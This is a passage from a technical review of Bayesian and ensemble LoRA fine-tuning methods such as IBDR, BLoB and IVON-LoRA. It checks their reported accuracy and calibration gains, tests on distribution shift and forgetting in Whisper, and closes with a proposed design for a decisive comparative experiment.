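The strongest evidence for encouraging diversity among adapters comes from IBDR, which trains interacting particles. In *Promoting Ensemble Diversity with Interactive Bayesian Distributional Robustness for Fine-tuning Foundation Models*, Pham, Truong and colleagues (2025) trained four LoRA particles together. At each step, they added a little noise to every particle, moved it a short distance in the direction that most increased its loss, and used the gradient there to update it. This favours parameter values where small changes raise the loss only slightly.

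The diversity term ignores the right answer. It takes each particle's probabilities for the wrong classes, scales them to a vector of length one, and measures the squared volume that the four vectors span. Two identical vectors span no area, while two perpendicular ones span the most. A particle can therefore keep 0.98 on the right class and differ only in where it puts the remaining 0.02, which avoids the damage that Abe and colleagues described. (The printed objective adds this volume to a loss that training minimises, which would reduce diversity, so the sign is probably a mistake.)

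Pham and colleagues tested IBDR on VTAB-1K, a set of 19 image tasks with 1,000 labelled examples each, using a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K. They report a mean accuracy of 73.6 percent for IBDR, 68.4 for one LoRA adapter and 67.0 for an ordinary ensemble. However, the 19 printed scores average 73.8 for IBDR and 72.0 for LoRA, which cuts the lead from 5.2 points to 1.8. IBDR still wins on 16 of the 19 tasks. Its mean ECE is also lower, at 0.14 against LoRA's 0.17.

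On six sets of common-sense questions with Llama-2-7B, IBDR scored 79.7 percent, compared with 77.7 for ordinary LoRA and 78.8 for BLoB. BLoB had a slightly lower ECE.

The ablation varies the weight α of the diversity term. The table gives percentage accuracy on textures (DTD), scenes from a simulated maze (DMLab) and house numbers (SVHN).

| α | DTD | DMLab | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.2 | 51.9 | 87.0 |
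| 0.02 | 71.7 | 53.6 | 91.3 |
| 0.5 | 70.9 | 53.2 | 90.6 |
| 3 | 68.3 | 48.6 | 86.3 |

A small diversity term adds 1.7 to 4.5 points, far more than the 0.29 that repulsion adds to ReBaPL with MaPLe. Part of the 4.5-point gain on DTD comes from tuning, because training without the term (α = 0) works better with a longer step towards higher loss. When both settings use their best step length, the gain on DTD falls to 2.5 points.

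It is less clear that the gain comes from disagreement between the particles. The study does not report how accurate the individual particles were, so it is possible that the diversity term improved each of them by regularising its wrong-class probabilities. The term also cannot work on tasks with two classes, because each particle then has only one wrong-class probability, which always becomes 1 after scaling, and the volume is always zero. With four particles, the volume can be nonzero only if there are at least five classes. Yet IBDR's largest gain over LoRA on the common-sense questions, 3.5 points, is on the small version of Winogrande, which offers two options. If the classes are the answer options, something other than this term must explain that gain.

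Using several particles in IBDR seems to help. On four satellite and medical image tasks, accuracy averaged 83.4 percent with one particle, 86.0 with four and 86.4 with eight. Each pass through the data took about three times as long with four particles as with one. With one particle, IBDR was slightly less accurate than ordinary LoRA, which averaged 84.3 percent on the same tasks.

The baselines look unequally tuned. On an object-counting task, the ordinary ensemble scored 46.6 percent and a single LoRA adapter 82.9. Averaging four adapters of that quality should not lose 36 points. For the same 19 tasks, *Lessons and Insights from a Unifying Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Mai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tuned LoRA and a range of other methods that train a single set of weights, and found that nearly all reached similar accuracy. Its LoRA scores average 74.4 percent, slightly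 above IBDR. Without CIFAR-100, where the study probably used a better checkpoint or different image processing, LoRA and IBDR both average 73.8. One well-tuned adapter may therefore do as well as four interacting ones.

Neither benchmark directly tests generalisation under shift, because the test examples come from the same datasets as the training examples. Pham and colleagues did test a model fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 on photographs of house numbers, and its confidence was suitably low. This tests only whether the model has low confidence on unfamiliar images, since no CIFAR-100 class is a correct label for a house number.

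### A prior that helps without averaging

In speech recognition, a Bayesian method improved results without any averaging. *Bayesian Low-Rank Factorization for Robust Model Adaptation* (Ugan, Pham and Waibel, 2025) adapted the speech model Whisper to conversations in which people switch between two languages. The method learned a Gaussian for every entry of both LoRA factors, with a narrow prior centred on zero (standard deviation 0.01), and used only the means of these Gaussians to transcribe speech.

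They then measured how well each adapted model still transcribed six languages: English, German, Arabic, Turkish, Mandarin and Spanish. Unadapted Whisper has an average error rate of 11.1 percent on these tests. The table gives error rates in percent, so lower is better.

| Adapted to | Method | Mixed speech | Six languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian Arabic and English | LoRA | 34.7 | 33.8 |
| | Bayesian, mean only | 38.2 | 20.4 |
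| Mandarin and English | LoRA | 17.8 | 62.8 |
| | Bayesian, mean only | 21.2 | 11.2 |
| Spanish and English | LoRA | 19.9 | 23.3 |
| | Bayesian, mean only | 20.7 | 10.5 |

The Bayesian adapters are 0.8 to 3.6 points worse on the new task but forget far less. Diversity at prediction time cannot be the reason they forget less, because there is only one model. The prior made the weight changes much smaller, with 99.7 percent of entries below 0.001 in size, compared with 4.1 percent for LoRA. *Adding Robust Code-Switching Capabilities to High Performance Multilingual ASR* (2026) gives the same explanation, that an adapter is more stable on other data when it changes fewer weights.

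But the study does not show that a Bayesian method is necessary. The part of its KL term that involves the means is an ordinary squared penalty, and the comparison does not include a LoRA adapter trained with that penalty but without noise. Lowering the learning rate or shrinking the finished adapter, as WiSE-FT does, might also have reduced the forgetting.

The Whisper study also did not test samples from the posterior. Cong and colleagues tested them in language models, repeating their comparison of centres and samples on shifted data. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on OpenBookQA and tested it on five college-level MMLU subjects, with five runs per method. ECE is in percent.

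| Method | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 42.1 | 34.2 | 2.16 |
| BLoB, centre | 41.2 | 16.2 | 1.33 |
| BLoB, samples | 39.6 | 12.0 | 1.29 |
| IVON-LoRA, centre | 42.4 | 13.1 | 1.29 |
| IVON-LoRA, samples | 41.8 | 12.0 | 1.27 |

Using only the centre of the posterior achieves at least 95 percent of the reduction in NLL, and sampling lowers accuracy by 0.6 to 1.6 points. Cong and colleagues also sampled from the IVON-LoRA posterior with its variance reduced to a fifth. Accuracy rose to 42.9 percent, but that is half a point above the centre, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. On these questions, nearly all the benefit comes from how the method trains the adapter.

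Averaging looks more useful when a model can generate many solutions and the answer is chosen by vote. On school maths problems with no deliberate distribution shift, drawing solutions from several IVON-LoRA samples helped more as the number of solutions grew. The reported improvement was 3.7 percent with 512 solutions from 64 sampled adapters.

### What a decisive experiment would need

A fair experiment would fine-tune the same checkpoint on the same data in at least five ways:

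1. One adapter with a well-tuned penalty.
2. The mean of a learned posterior, used as a single adapter.
3. An ensemble of separately trained adapters, each with the penalty from the first method.
4. One model that averages the weight changes $BA$ of those same adapters.
5. Samples from the posterior whose mean is the second method.

Comparing these in pairs separates the explanations.

| Comparison | What it measures |
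|---|---|
| Posterior mean and penalised adapter | Effect of training with the prior and noise |
| Posterior samples and posterior mean | Effect of averaging predictions |
| Posterior samples and ensemble | Whether members need to come from a posterior |
| Ensemble and averaged model | Whether the members need to stay separate |

Researchers should give each method the same number of tuning trials and score them on validation data from the training distribution. They should also fit a temperature for every method, because temperature scaling alone often achieves most of the calibration gain. To test whether extra computation explains the gains, they should compare the ensemble with a single adapter on a larger checkpoint, chosen so that both take the same time per prediction.

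To test diversity itself, researchers would need a large pool of adapters from which to form groups whose members are equally accurate on validation data but disagree to different degrees. Mai and colleagues found that different adaptation methods make different mistakes despite similar accuracy, so mixing methods would provide such a pool. The experiment should compare the groups' accuracy on shifted data. Matching the groups' mean Brier scores on the shifted data would make the experiment uninformative, because the identity above guarantees that the more diverse group's averaged prediction would then score better.

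Three seeds are too few to detect small differences in accuracy reliably. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point, detecting a one-point difference with 80 percent probability takes about 16 runs per method, and detecting a half-point difference takes about 63. Sharing seeds and test questions between methods can lower these numbers. Small adapters train fast enough to make this many runs practical. In Bayesian Adaptation Gym, one training run takes 5 to 20 minutes, so 16 ensembles of ten adapters would take at most about 53 hours on one graphics processor. The experiment should also cover several checkpoints, because BLoB's effect on circuits in a new format reversed between two model sizes.

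Some existing studies come close to answering this question. Samplawski and colleagues compare single adapters, temperature scaling, an ensemble and posterior samples on shifted data, using four seeds. But they copied each method's specific settings from its original code without retuning them, and they report neither the posterior mean nor an averaged model. Cong and colleagues report the posterior mean but don't include an ensemble of separate runs.

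Kuśmierczyk and colleagues isolate the effect of posterior width most cleanly. They fine-tune RoBERTa-large, a language model, once for each training set and seed, then vary only the prior precision of a Laplace approximation around the fine-tuned model. An extremely high precision gives the MAP prediction. However, they do not deliberately test under distribution shift, and three of their four datasets have two classes, where averaging over the posterior in this way can change the model's confidence but not its answers.

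Future studies could easily include the posterior mean, since both *Bayesian-LoRA* and *BaLoRA* (2026) can already predict from either the mean or samples of the same trained adapter. Varying disagreement among equally accurate adapters would take more work, and none of these studies does so.
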